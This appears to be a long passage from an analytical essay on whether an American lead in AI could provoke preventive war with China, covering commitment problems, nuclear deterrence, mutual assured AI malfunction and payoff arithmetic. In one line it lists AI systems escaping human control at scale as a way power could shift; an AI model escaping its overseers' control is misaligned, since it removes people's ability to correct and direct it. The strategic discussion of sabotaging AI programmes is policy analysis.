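Patell and Guest examine a promise more modest than a promise to share, in which the United States pledges not to "trample" its adversaries, meaning that it would not use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. Even this promise faces two difficulties. A promise to share would face both, and would also require the leader to give something up every year.

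One commitment problem is called the power-shift problem. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial after power shifts. Suppose the United States agreed to forfeit assets worth a tenth of its current annual output if it broke its word. If AI then made its economy fifty times larger, the forfeit would be worth 0.2% of a year's output. Evidence about intentions also loses value, because a government's behaviour while rivals constrain it may be a poor guide to what it would do without them.

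The other difficulty is that the leading state's intentions may change. Models of signalling between states usually give each state a fixed "type", such as restrained or aggressive, which its rivals try to work out. But a state's type can change when a new president takes office or a sitting president has a change of mind, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. They think adversaries might expect American aims to become more aggressive as dominance came within reach, particularly since no official has ever held so much power. China's promises would be open to the same doubt, since the successors of a Chinese leader who offered to share might have different aims.

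They make this precise with a simple inequality. Let *c* be what a preventive war would cost the laggard, *V* what it would lose if the leader trampled it, and *p* the chance that a leader who is restrained today later turns aggressive. The laggard holds off only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

If being trampled would be ten times as bad as a war, a chance of just over 10% is enough to make the laggard attack. If each new administration had a 5% chance of turning aggressive, the total risk would be just under 10% after two changes of administration and 14% after three. The laggard can tolerate much more risk if war would be nearly as bad as being trampled, as it might be between nuclear powers. The inequality also assumes that an attack would reliably stop the leader. If it might fail, the laggard has less reason to attack.

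### The case from abundance

This might matter less if AI made the world so rich that even a small share was worth having. The leader that would lose only 0.02 per period by reneging could credibly promise just 1.8% of the total. But if the economy became fifty times larger, that share would equal 90% of today's entire economy, almost twice what the laggard would get from an even split today.

An economy growing at 4% a year takes about a century to become fifty times larger. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI without an agreement to slow down. Output might not grow as fast as technology, but fiftyfold growth would no longer be far off.

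The previous section's gloomier conclusion, that a richer future gives the laggard more to fight for, rested on valuing every unit of wealth equally. But people usually value extra wealth less as they get richer. A common measure of wellbeing that reflects this is the logarithm of wealth, which counts each doubling the same. Forethought gives an example in which China and the United States each control 10 units of resources and have an equal chance of winning a decisive advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. On the logarithmic measure, this gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed 100 units, or 1% of the winner's prize. A credible promise of 1.8% would therefore beat the gamble, even before counting the damage a conflict might do.

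The engineer Eric Drexler has made the fullest version of this argument. In a conference talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) considered how conflict would change if humanity had a thousand times as many resources. He worked through the incentives in a 2024 essay of the same title, published on AI Prospects. When resources are fixed, whatever one side gains the other loses. If they grow by half, both sides can gain, but each still has a strong reason to grab most of the increase. If they grow a thousandfold, almost all of the improvement comes from getting any substantial share. On the logarithmic measure, a side that keeps its half of the total gains about 6.9 from the growth. Taking 90% instead would add only about 0.6, and attempting it might start a war that destroyed everything.

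Drexler adds that some wants can be satisfied completely, and that people can share information without using it up. The leader would lose almost nothing by sharing the design of a new drug, so it would have little reason to break a promise to do so. He calls futures that nearly everyone would prefer to the present "Paretotopian", after the economist Vilfredo Pareto.

But the 0.6 does not shrink as the economy grows, because on the logarithmic measure, moving from 50% to 90% adds the same amount whether the total is today's economy or one a thousand times larger. Before the growth, it looks small next to the 6.9 that a war would put at risk. Afterwards, the leader already has its half, and if it is dominant, it can take the rest without risking a war. Drexler acknowledges in a footnote that his argument depends on people making one choice from their present position, and that "a series of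 incremental decisions is not the same as a single decision". The leader, however, will decide again after the growth, which is the problem Kydland and Prescott described. Abundance gives both sides a strong reason to want a deal now, but the leader will have a reason to keep it later only if it has by then stopped caring much about extra wealth.

If the laggard mainly wants higher living standards, 1.8% of a vastly larger economy might well satisfy it. But it should compare the offer with what it would get by refusing, rather than with what it has today. Its own economy might also grow enormously if the technology spread.

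A laggard that fears for its security has less reason to be satisfied. Its 1.8% would not protect it from a state that controlled most of the rest, and the leader could threaten to cut off the payments whenever it wanted something. Drexler accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He believes that defences could make states secure even if their resources were very unequal, but leaves the details to be discussed elsewhere. If he is right, the leader could not impose its will on the laggard and so would not have a decisive strategic advantage.

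Status is harder still to share, because two countries can't both be ahead. Drexler thinks greater wealth would only partly reduce this problem. A government that wanted its country to be a great power might regard 1.8% as a humiliation, however comfortable its citizens were. Its leaders, who would accept or reject the deal, might also care more about staying in office than about consumption.

Rendall and colleagues cite Drexler, along with MacAskill and Moorhouse, for the possibility that scarcity might largely stop causing conflict. For the opposing view, they cite *The Mirage of Abundance*, a forthcoming article in which Jens Jørund Tyssedal denies that AI can end scarcity.

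### Reasons to share without enforcement

A dominant leader might also share because it wanted to, and abundance greatly reduces how generous it would have to be. Suppose it uses the logarithmic measure for both countries, but gives the laggard's wellbeing only a fraction *a* of the weight that it gives its own. It then chooses the share *s* that maximises

ln(1 − *s*) + *a* ln *s*,

which is *s* = *a*/(1 + *a*). If it cares about the laggard a fiftieth as much as about itself, it will freely hand over about 2%, slightly more than the 1.8% that others could force it to pay in the earlier example. This motive doesn't weaken when the laggard loses the power to retaliate, though it might if the leader's intentions changed.

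The leader may also gain from trade. Even if its AI systems could make everything more cheaply than the laggard, its land, minerals and machines would still be limited, and it might do better to buy some goods abroad. A prosperous laggard would be a better customer. But trade only gives the leader a reason to deal on whatever terms suit the leader at the time, which may be much less generous than those it promised.

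A dominant power's domestic values could also affect whether it keeps its promise. Acemoglu and Robinson, examining why nineteenth-century elites extended the vote, concluded that the threat of revolution was the main reason poorer men gained it in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. They accepted that changes in social values and other forces probably contributed, especially when women gained the vote. So people who hold power sometimes give part of it away under little threat, but this is weak evidence about how a state would treat a foreign rival.

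Generosity towards China's people might not reassure its government either. A dominant United States that cared about Chinese citizens could share its medicines and wealth with them and, for the same reason, try to change how they are governed. Amodei's hope that AI would help dissidents and get information past censors is generous in this way.

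## Whether leading in AI would shift power enough

In Fearon's model, the laggard attacks only if the power shift is large, foreseeable, and too quick for the leader to compensate the laggard. Thirty years after publishing the model, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon concluded that AGI, a term he uses broadly enough to include superintelligence, probably could not give one country such an advantage over another. His main reason is nuclear weapons.

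### Wrestling matches and auctions

Before 1945, a state's ability to defend itself depended on the size of its forces relative to its enemy's, and therefore on its economy and allies. Nuclear weapons weakened that connection, because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. It would be almost helpless against a determined great power if it had neither nuclear weapons nor a powerful ally. Its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion, and the United States, despite its far larger arsenal, has been unable to make it stop building bombs. Fearon argues that a country that grew enormously rich through AI would similarly be unable to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

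This protection depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Fearon compares great-power conflicts before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. When both sides have second-strike capability, an intense conflict is more like an auction, in which states bid by running a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. A state losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, so the result depends at least as much on how much each side cares about the issue as on who has the stronger army.

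In the running example, suppose the leader becomes certain to win on the battlefield but would lose 4 units to retaliation. War would then be worth 10 − 4 = 6 to the leader, so it could leave the laggard as much as 0.4 per period and still have no reason to fight. That is as much as the laggard could expect from fighting before the shift. But the laggard can count on this share only if the leader believes the laggard would retaliate.

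A Chinese threat to use nuclear weapons is believable if the alternative is the overthrow of China's government, but not if the United States has merely supplied a weaker AI model than it promised or charged too much for a new medicine. Fearon limits his claim about resisting coercion to matters important enough to the threatened state. If he is right, China has less need of an American promise in order to feel secure, but its nuclear weapons would not help it collect most of the benefits the promise covers.

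### Disarming strikes and perfect defences

Fearon argues that AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent only if it made possible either a first strike that destroyed the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. AI might improve the simulations, but the attacker would have no real data to check their accuracy. The defender could also make the strike harder by deploying decoys. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, some states could move them into large lakes such as Superior, Baikal or Qinghai.

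A cyberattack might disable the rival's command systems instead. Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered. The defender could isolate its systems more strictly from outside networks and protect its messages with printed tables of random codes.

Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys would multiply the number of objects to track. A missile shield would also not stop bombs delivered another way. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs into countries despite great efforts to stop them, and asks why they could not bring in small nuclear devices. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered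 torpedo.

Fearon makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, since air gaps and submarines are little use if the attacker can brainwash the officers in charge of them. But he considers persuasion on that scale fanciful. He concludes that a sudden decisive advantage is too unlikely to justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks. He is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups make biological weapons or spread distrust within societies.

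He does expect some smaller shifts. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to cross ground where the other side can find and hit them.

### Whether countermeasures would come in time

Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In Situational Awareness, he predicts swarms of autonomous drones, impenetrable missile defence, and hacking that could cripple much of an adversary's military. Rendall and colleagues report that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose a new form of deterrence in their 2025 strategy for superintelligence, have similar worries about submarines, mobile launchers and missile defence.

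*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), illustrates how such rapid progress could affect submarines. If AI made undersea sensing improve ten times faster from 2030, the technology would make a century's worth of progress by 2040. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, sensing would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's life. The example is hypothetical, and a navy would still have to build and deploy the sensors, but it suggests that a deterrent could become vulnerable within the lifetime of a single class of submarine.

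Rendall and colleagues also object to how Fearon reasons about superintelligence. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of, and prefers to ask what it could not do. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were once hard to conceive of, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. The objection is a good reason to be less confident in Fearon's list of countermeasures, but it doesn't show that a disarming strike would work, because ignorance about superintelligence makes that uncertain too.

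A leader can't test a first strike beforehand, so it should be reluctant to risk its cities on one. But the laggard can't test its deterrent against superintelligence either, and it may worry that the leader will become more confident over time.

The sharpest disagreement with Fearon in the same volume comes from the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and it concerns how much time states would have to adapt. He points out that nuclear deterrence became fairly stable only after governments had spent years developing its concepts, holding talks and building confidence. With AI, he thinks, the strategic situation could change within weeks or months. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. A state that expected a rival to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might then feel compelled to strike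 first, even on incomplete information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, although he is describing a preventive attack.

A fast shift leaves the laggard less time to protect itself and the leader less time to compensate it. The countermeasures Fearon describes include moving submarines, strengthening command systems and perhaps building new weapons. A laggard with ten years' warning could do all of these, but one with six months might manage only a few.

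The leader would also need time to turn its AI advantage into military power. Fearon notes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm requires manufacturing, training and thousands of small decisions before it becomes a military capability. So for most weapons, an intelligence explosion lasting a few months would not produce an equally fast shift in military power. Cyber weapons are the most likely exception, because an attacker can copy software almost immediately. Fearon accepts that if only one side could defeat cyberattacks and disable its rival's command systems, its conventional operations could become much stronger, at least for a while. He doesn't know whether such a capability is realistic.

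### Turning better AI into power

Even a large lead in AI might bring little power if the leader could not put it to use. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state would have to apply it to valuable tasks more cheaply than it could do them by other means, and it might sometimes fail to do so.

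Stokes identifies five ways that AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China. It could increase economic growth, give one country more influence over information, create new military capabilities, escape human control on a large scale, or have knock-on political effects. These changes might not all favour the leader, since a country that lost control of its AI systems could end up weaker than one that had developed them more slowly.

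Several of the security experts Pruet and colleagues interviewed also thought adoption would be decisive. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a diner at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think any advantage could be short-lived because rivals could steal the technology through espionage.

Others expect an early lead to keep growing. A RAND report describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which better AI leads to wider use, which pays for further investment, until the countries behind can no longer catch up. Situational Awareness suggests that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year and leave other economies far behind within a decade.

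But growth may be one of the less dangerous ways for power to shift. Suppose two economies start out equal, and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 5%. The faster one would be twice as large as the other after a little over three years and more than eight times as large after ten. The leader would have years to compensate the laggard and the wealth to do it, which it might not have after a sudden military breakthrough. However, Krainin showed that a slow shift can also cause a war if it lasts long enough.

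### How far ahead the United States is

The size of the American lead depends heavily on whether one counts chips or compares models. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of the research group's estimates from 2026, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. One of China's large data centres, run by Huawei at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

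Huawei may fall further behind the American chip designer Nvidia in producing AI computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as its domestic supply in 2028, Epoch estimates that it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

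Comparisons of the models themselves suggest a much smaller lead. *US vs China*, a website citing Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, puts the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The figure is secondhand, and a gap in test scores is weak evidence of military power. Still, it fits poorly with the idea that the United States is already close to a decisive strategic advantage.

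The chip gap could matter more later. Brundage expects that even if the United States remains ahead in AI itself, other states will stay close behind and be limited mainly by how much computing power they have to adapt and run it. If two countries had equally capable models but one could run ten times as many copies, that country would be more powerful. Whether the extra copies would lead to better weapons or faster growth depends on the conversion problems that Stokes describes.

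There is also some evidence that progress has sped up. In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. If the faster rate continued, a six-month lead would represent as much progress on this measure as about three and a half years at the old rate.

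This may not be a lasting acceleration. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and pointed out that loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted that two broader indexes of AI capability do not show the same break in trend.

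There is also evidence from measures other than loss. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported fast progress in the abilities most useful for AI research and said that these were becoming harder to measure. An intelligence explosion would depend on such abilities. Self-reported estimates of how much AI already increases researchers' productivity range from about twofold to fourfold, but METR (2026) notes that the studies behind both figures advise great caution.

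Faster progress doesn't necessarily mean a larger power shift, because China's models may also be improving faster. But if the American lead stays the same number of months, faster progress widens the gap in capability and gives China less time to respond to each advance.

### When beliefs matter more than the real shift

China's leaders will act on the shift in power they expect, which may differ from the one that happens. The political scientist Karl Mueller argues in the RAND volume that stability depends less on how fast AGI approaches than on what decision-makers believe about it. Even if Fearon is right about submarines and missile defence, Chinese leaders who disagree with him might attack to prevent a shift that would not have happened anyway.

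Fearon may be right that dominance is unlikely, but a laggard that agreed with him could still attack if it expected a war to do it fairly little damage. In the running example, suppose the leader has some chance of becoming fully dominant in the second period, and that otherwise the balance stays even. The leader offers the whole first unit, and the laggard expects 4 from fighting now. Waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 if dominance is impossible, but only 1 if it is certain. The laggard therefore attacks if it puts the chance of dominance above one in six. If a war would reduce its payoff by 3 units instead of 1, the threshold rises to 44%, and if the reduction would be more than 4, it never attacks.

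Doubt that AI will shift power can also help prevent war. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes preventive war less likely. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* similarly expects little preventive conflict if policymakers accept that the military advantages of AGI are limited. If policymakers were wrong, the lagging state would miss its chance to stop the shift, and the leader would become dominant without having to make a credible promise to share.

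Stokes finds that Beijing is giving AGI higher priority, but that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, does not treat it as the guiding aim. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then learn from them by spying and put the technology to better use. A government with these views would have little reason to attack, but its views could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues think preventive war would become especially likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

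The political scientist Sarah Kreps considers uncertainty the main danger. In her chapter of the RAND volume, she argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during a long approach to AGI in which progress is unclear. She would prefer faster development with enough openness for governments to follow each other's progress. She hopes that AGI could then help them predict how crises would unfold.

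Openness would help keep the peace if the two sides disagreed about who was ahead. It could provoke conflict if the laggard was about to lose most of its power and was staying peaceful only because it did not know. OpenAI's loss data could have either effect in Beijing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that publishing the data gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

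Both governments can make rough forecasts of computing power, because data centres and chip factories are large and take years to build. Even these forecasts are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (a measure based on Nvidia's H100 chip) into China by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* warns that without better information about customers, the US government cannot know how China uses its chips. The arrival of AGI may be even harder to see. Stokes thinks it might not be a single event, and might not be observable from outside. Chinese leaders can foresee a shortage of chips years ahead, but not how much military power they will lose because of it.

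## When attacking a leading AI program would be rational

Chinese leaders who doubted the American promise to share would still have to decide whether attacking would leave them better off than waiting. The running example comes closer to that decision if the laggard can have some confidence in the promise and its attack can fail.

### A promise the laggard half believes

As before, the good yields 1 unit per period, the two states are evenly matched today, and a war is worth 5 − *c* to the laggard. If the laggard waits, the leader hands over the whole first unit. The leader then becomes dominant with probability *q*, in which case the laggard expects a share *s* of every later unit. If the leader does not become dominant, the two states split each later unit equally. (A leader that drove a hard bargain would leave the laggard only 0.4, but an equal split keeps the arithmetic simple.) All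 the later periods together are worth nine times one period's share, so waiting is worth

1 + 9[*qs* + (1 − *q*) × 0.5].

Suppose the leader has an even chance of gaining dominance, and the laggard expects a dominant leader to share nothing. Waiting is then worth 3.25, and the laggard attacks if war would cost it less than 1.75. Now suppose the leader has promised a share of 0.4, and the laggard thinks there is an even chance that it will keep its word. The expected share is 0.2, waiting is worth 4.15, and the laggard attacks only if war would cost it less than 0.85. In the earlier examples war cost the laggard 1, so this half-believed promise would be enough to prevent an attack.

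| Chance of dominance (*q*) | Expected later share (*s*) | Value of waiting | Laggard attacks if war costs it less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.15 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.45 | 3.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 3.07 | 1.93 |

A leader can also cancel the effect of its own promise by convincing the laggard that dominance is likely. If the laggard believes that dominance is 90% likely and that the leader would then have a 50% chance of honoring a promised share of 0.4, waiting is worth 3.07. That is less than the 3.25 it was worth with no promise and an even chance of escaping dominance. Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to make its offer once its victory was clear, which is when the value of waiting depends most on whether the laggard believes the promise.

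Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, describes a similar problem for government advisers in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*. Leaders who understand how powerful AI might become are more likely to attack a rival's programme, so informing them could make war more likely. He doesn't think this is enough reason to keep them uninformed. But it does mean that American officials who emphasise the value of AI dominance to domestic audiences could also make a Chinese attack more likely, because Beijing hears them too.

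### Attacks that might fail

Valuing war at 5 − *c* assumes that an attack reliably stops the leader's rise. Suppose an attack halts the programme only 60% of the time, and the leader takes everything if it fails. Attacking is then worth 0.6 × 5 − *c*, or 3 − *c*. If the leader has a 50% chance of achieving dominance and the laggard expects no share, waiting is worth 3.25, so the laggard waits even if *c* is zero.

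Doubts about whether an attack would work can therefore prevent one, but they are less likely to do so as dominance becomes more certain. If *q* is 0.9 and the laggard still expects nothing, waiting is worth only 1.45. The laggard then attacks, with a 60% chance of success, if its losses from attacking would be less than 1.55.

The laggard also has more reason to attack if failure would not be a disaster. If nobody traces a failed act of sabotage, the laggard is back where it started, with waiting still worth 3.25. Even a 20% chance of success then makes an attempt worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3.25 = 3.6 before costs, so the laggard tries if the attempt costs it less than 0.35. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, likewise argues that poor odds do little to discourage an attacker if attacking costs little. He also notes that attacks small enough to conceal may achieve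 less. A delay of a few weeks would be worth far less than 5 to the laggard unless it could use the time to catch up or to strike a better bargain.

If China openly attacked the United States, or the reverse, the largest part of *c* would be the risk of nuclear war. A one-in-ten chance of a nuclear exchange in which the laggard lost 20 units, twice the value of the whole good, would by itself add 2 to *c*. That is enough to prevent an attack in every case in the table except the one where the laggard is nearly sure of being dominated and expects to get nothing afterwards.

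Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think either country might take that risk if the alternative were letting its rival gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Why the leader might be the attacker

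The most direct study of these risks is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025). They worked through three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war. They judged the absolute probability of war to be low, but thought a state was more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

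Their framework has four variables, which Clark quotes: the nature of the expected power shift, how well different preventive strategies would work, what those strategies would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. These correspond fairly closely to the quantities in the example. They count excessive demands by a rival once it is stronger as "conflict", so a state that considers conflict inevitable expects *s* to be close to zero.

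On this account, the risk of an attack is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the state that is behind has more reason to think it can catch up.

The state with the AGI monopoly is the likelier attacker because it has a lead to lose. Once the laggard looks likely to build AGI too, the leader becomes the declining state in Fearon's model.

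Suppose the leader would certainly win a war today but expects the laggard to catch up next period and stay level. If the leader waits, it can take the whole unit now and half of every later one, which is worth 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Winning a war is worth 10 minus the war's cost, so the leader attacks if war would cost it less than 4.5. The corresponding limit is 4 for a laggard that is certain it will be dominated and left with nothing.

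The small gap between those limits depends on the numbers chosen for the example. A more important difference is that the leader would probably suffer smaller losses in a war, because it would have better means of attack and perhaps better defences against retaliation. It would also know from experience what AGI can do, whereas a laggard deciding whether to prevent AGI must rely on a forecast. These advantages make a leader's attack more plausible, though they matter much less if, as Fearon expects, its rival can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

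A cautious laggard might accept the leader's offer to share but keep its own AGI programme going in case the leader broke its word. The leader would see that programme as a threat to its monopoly. Aschenbrenner's deal included a nonproliferation regime, and such a regime needs a way to deal with states that will not comply. The leader could attack a rival's programme and describe the attack as enforcing the agreement. A promise not to interfere in China's domestic affairs would not clearly rule this out.

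American analysts have begun to discuss such an attack. Stokes's report on AGI and superpower competition, which CNAS published in August 2026, divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. The pressure on the laggard to attack should peak in the second phase, when it can still prevent a monopoly. By the third phase, the leader has a monopoly to defend.

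The report recommends an exercise to explore when and how Washington could try to halt a Chinese AGI programme. It also recommends that Washington prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Its other recommendations include diplomatic channels with China and better ways to track progress towards AGI.

Press coverage focused on bombing. At an online event the week after publication, Stokes said that American agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, including military strikes on Chinese data centres. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an entry with a machine-written summary in a database of AI incidents, makes this sound like a plan that CNAS wants the government to carry out. But the report's summary recommends an exercise, which could equally persuade officials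 that strikes would be a terrible idea.

Still, Chinese planners would have reason to pay attention, because Stokes is a former White House official and was advising the state that expects to lead. His report is only weak evidence of what an American government would do, but if it lowers the share that China expects from a dominant United States, waiting looks slightly worse. A similar proposal from a Chinese institute would have the same effect on American planners.

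### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that threats to attack AI programs could keep the peace. They say a great power will sabotage a rival's program if the rival is heading for a monopoly on superintelligence, by cyberattack if possible and by physical attack if necessary. In their view, because each state knows this about the others, none dares to make an outright bid for dominance. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

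If MAIM worked, no state would become dominant, so nobody would have to rely on a dominant state's promise to share. Its proponents want states to make the threat more stable by agreeing on clear steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three steps and estimates how likely each is to hold. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If both happen, he thinks there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking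 a world war. Multiplying these gives a probability of about 25% that all three steps hold.

The first two steps alone give 42%, but Delaney includes cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, which he thinks China would be much more likely to use than missiles. A campaign of sabotage that both governments kept below the level of open war would be consistent with both his estimate and Burdette and Demelash's finding that war is unlikely. Delaney's figures are personal judgements about events with no close precedent, so they are mainly useful for showing where the argument could fail.

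One objection to the proposal concerns when to attack. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) responded to the proposal soon after it appeared, and Mazarr has since restated its objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Mazarr argues that neither side is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Each side would watch the other with something close to paranoia, and the outcome could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

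Delaney agrees that there are no clear red lines. The leader could add computing power in small steps, none alarming enough to provoke an attack. But he doubts that deterrence needs a precise threshold. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, and he thinks the uncertainty still restrains it. China could also begin with minor sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate.

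The comparison with aircraft is of limited help because both sides can see an aircraft cross a border, and each incident is fairly small. With AI, the laggard may have to judge whether a training run it cannot see will end its independence. If the laggard is vague about its threshold for attacking, the leader might be more careful, but the vagueness doesn't help the laggard know when to act.

The critics also question whether the threat is credible. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney, by contrast, describes computing power as very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage. They are partly discussing different tasks, since crippling a country's whole AI industry would take far more than delaying its most advanced project by six months. Such a delay may be feasible, but the leader could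 repair the damage and carry on with better security.

A state that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked it might be able to block an attack, so a threatened state's best response could be to hurry. Mazarr also thinks the analogy with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Mutual assured destruction depended on neither side gaining from a first strike, because the other could still retaliate. MAIM would make striking first the normal way to enforce the rules.

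I think a nuclear threat differs from a MAIM threat because it protects something that already exists, such as a country's territory, and that country can carry on as before while the threat is in force. A country making a MAIM threat is demanding that a rival give up something it is still building, and keep giving it up for years.

Delaney adds that the arrangement could last only if each side could verify what the other was doing, because otherwise both would be tempted to try a secret breakout.

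Mazarr instead expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment offers anyone complete dominance. He therefore proposes an alternative in which the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while making those programmes harder to destroy. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and that the temptation to attack could return if a single clear threshold appeared and one side faced strategic defeat.

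### Protecting the programme

Several of the RAND authors prefer making attacks fail to threatening to carry them out. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare counters to an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. The RAND study that Clark summarises recommends dispersed and fortified data centres with spare capacity, so that progress doesn't depend on a few vulnerable sites.

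Protective measures are expensive, and the leader pays for most of them in advance. An attacker can also look for whatever the leader has left undefended. But Mueller finds these measures attractive because most of them add little to the leader's ability to attack others.

Dispersing and fortifying the leader's data centres makes it harder for the laggard to punish a broken promise. The largest share that a dominant leader can credibly promise is δ*L*, where *L* is the damage that others can do to it each period. Suppose δ is 0.9, and *L* is 0.3 while the data centres are exposed but 0.1 once they are dispersed and fortified. The largest credible share then falls from 0.27 to 0.09. If the leader has an even chance of becoming dominant, the value of waiting falls from about 4.5 to about 3.7.

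If the same measures reduce an attack's chance of success from certainty to 60%, the laggard no longer has any reason to attack, because attacking is worth at most 3. The leader is safer, but the laggard is worse off than before. Mueller recognises that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters an attack and the vulnerability that reassures its rival. Deliberately leaving the American AI industry exposed would also be difficult, since private companies own most of it and much of it is duplicated.

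### Racing, spying and accepting the offer

A laggard that distrusts the promise can try to catch up, which may be less harmful to it than war. In the example, suppose a crash programme would cut the chance of the leader's dominance from 50% to 30%. With no expected share, the value of waiting rises from 3.25 to 4.15, so the programme is worth up to 0.9 to the laggard. By coincidence, the half-believed promise in the table was also worth 0.9. If the laggard would lose 2 from war, fighting is worth only 3, so it races instead. A laggard that believed the promise would have less to fear from the leader's dominance, and so less reason to race or attack.

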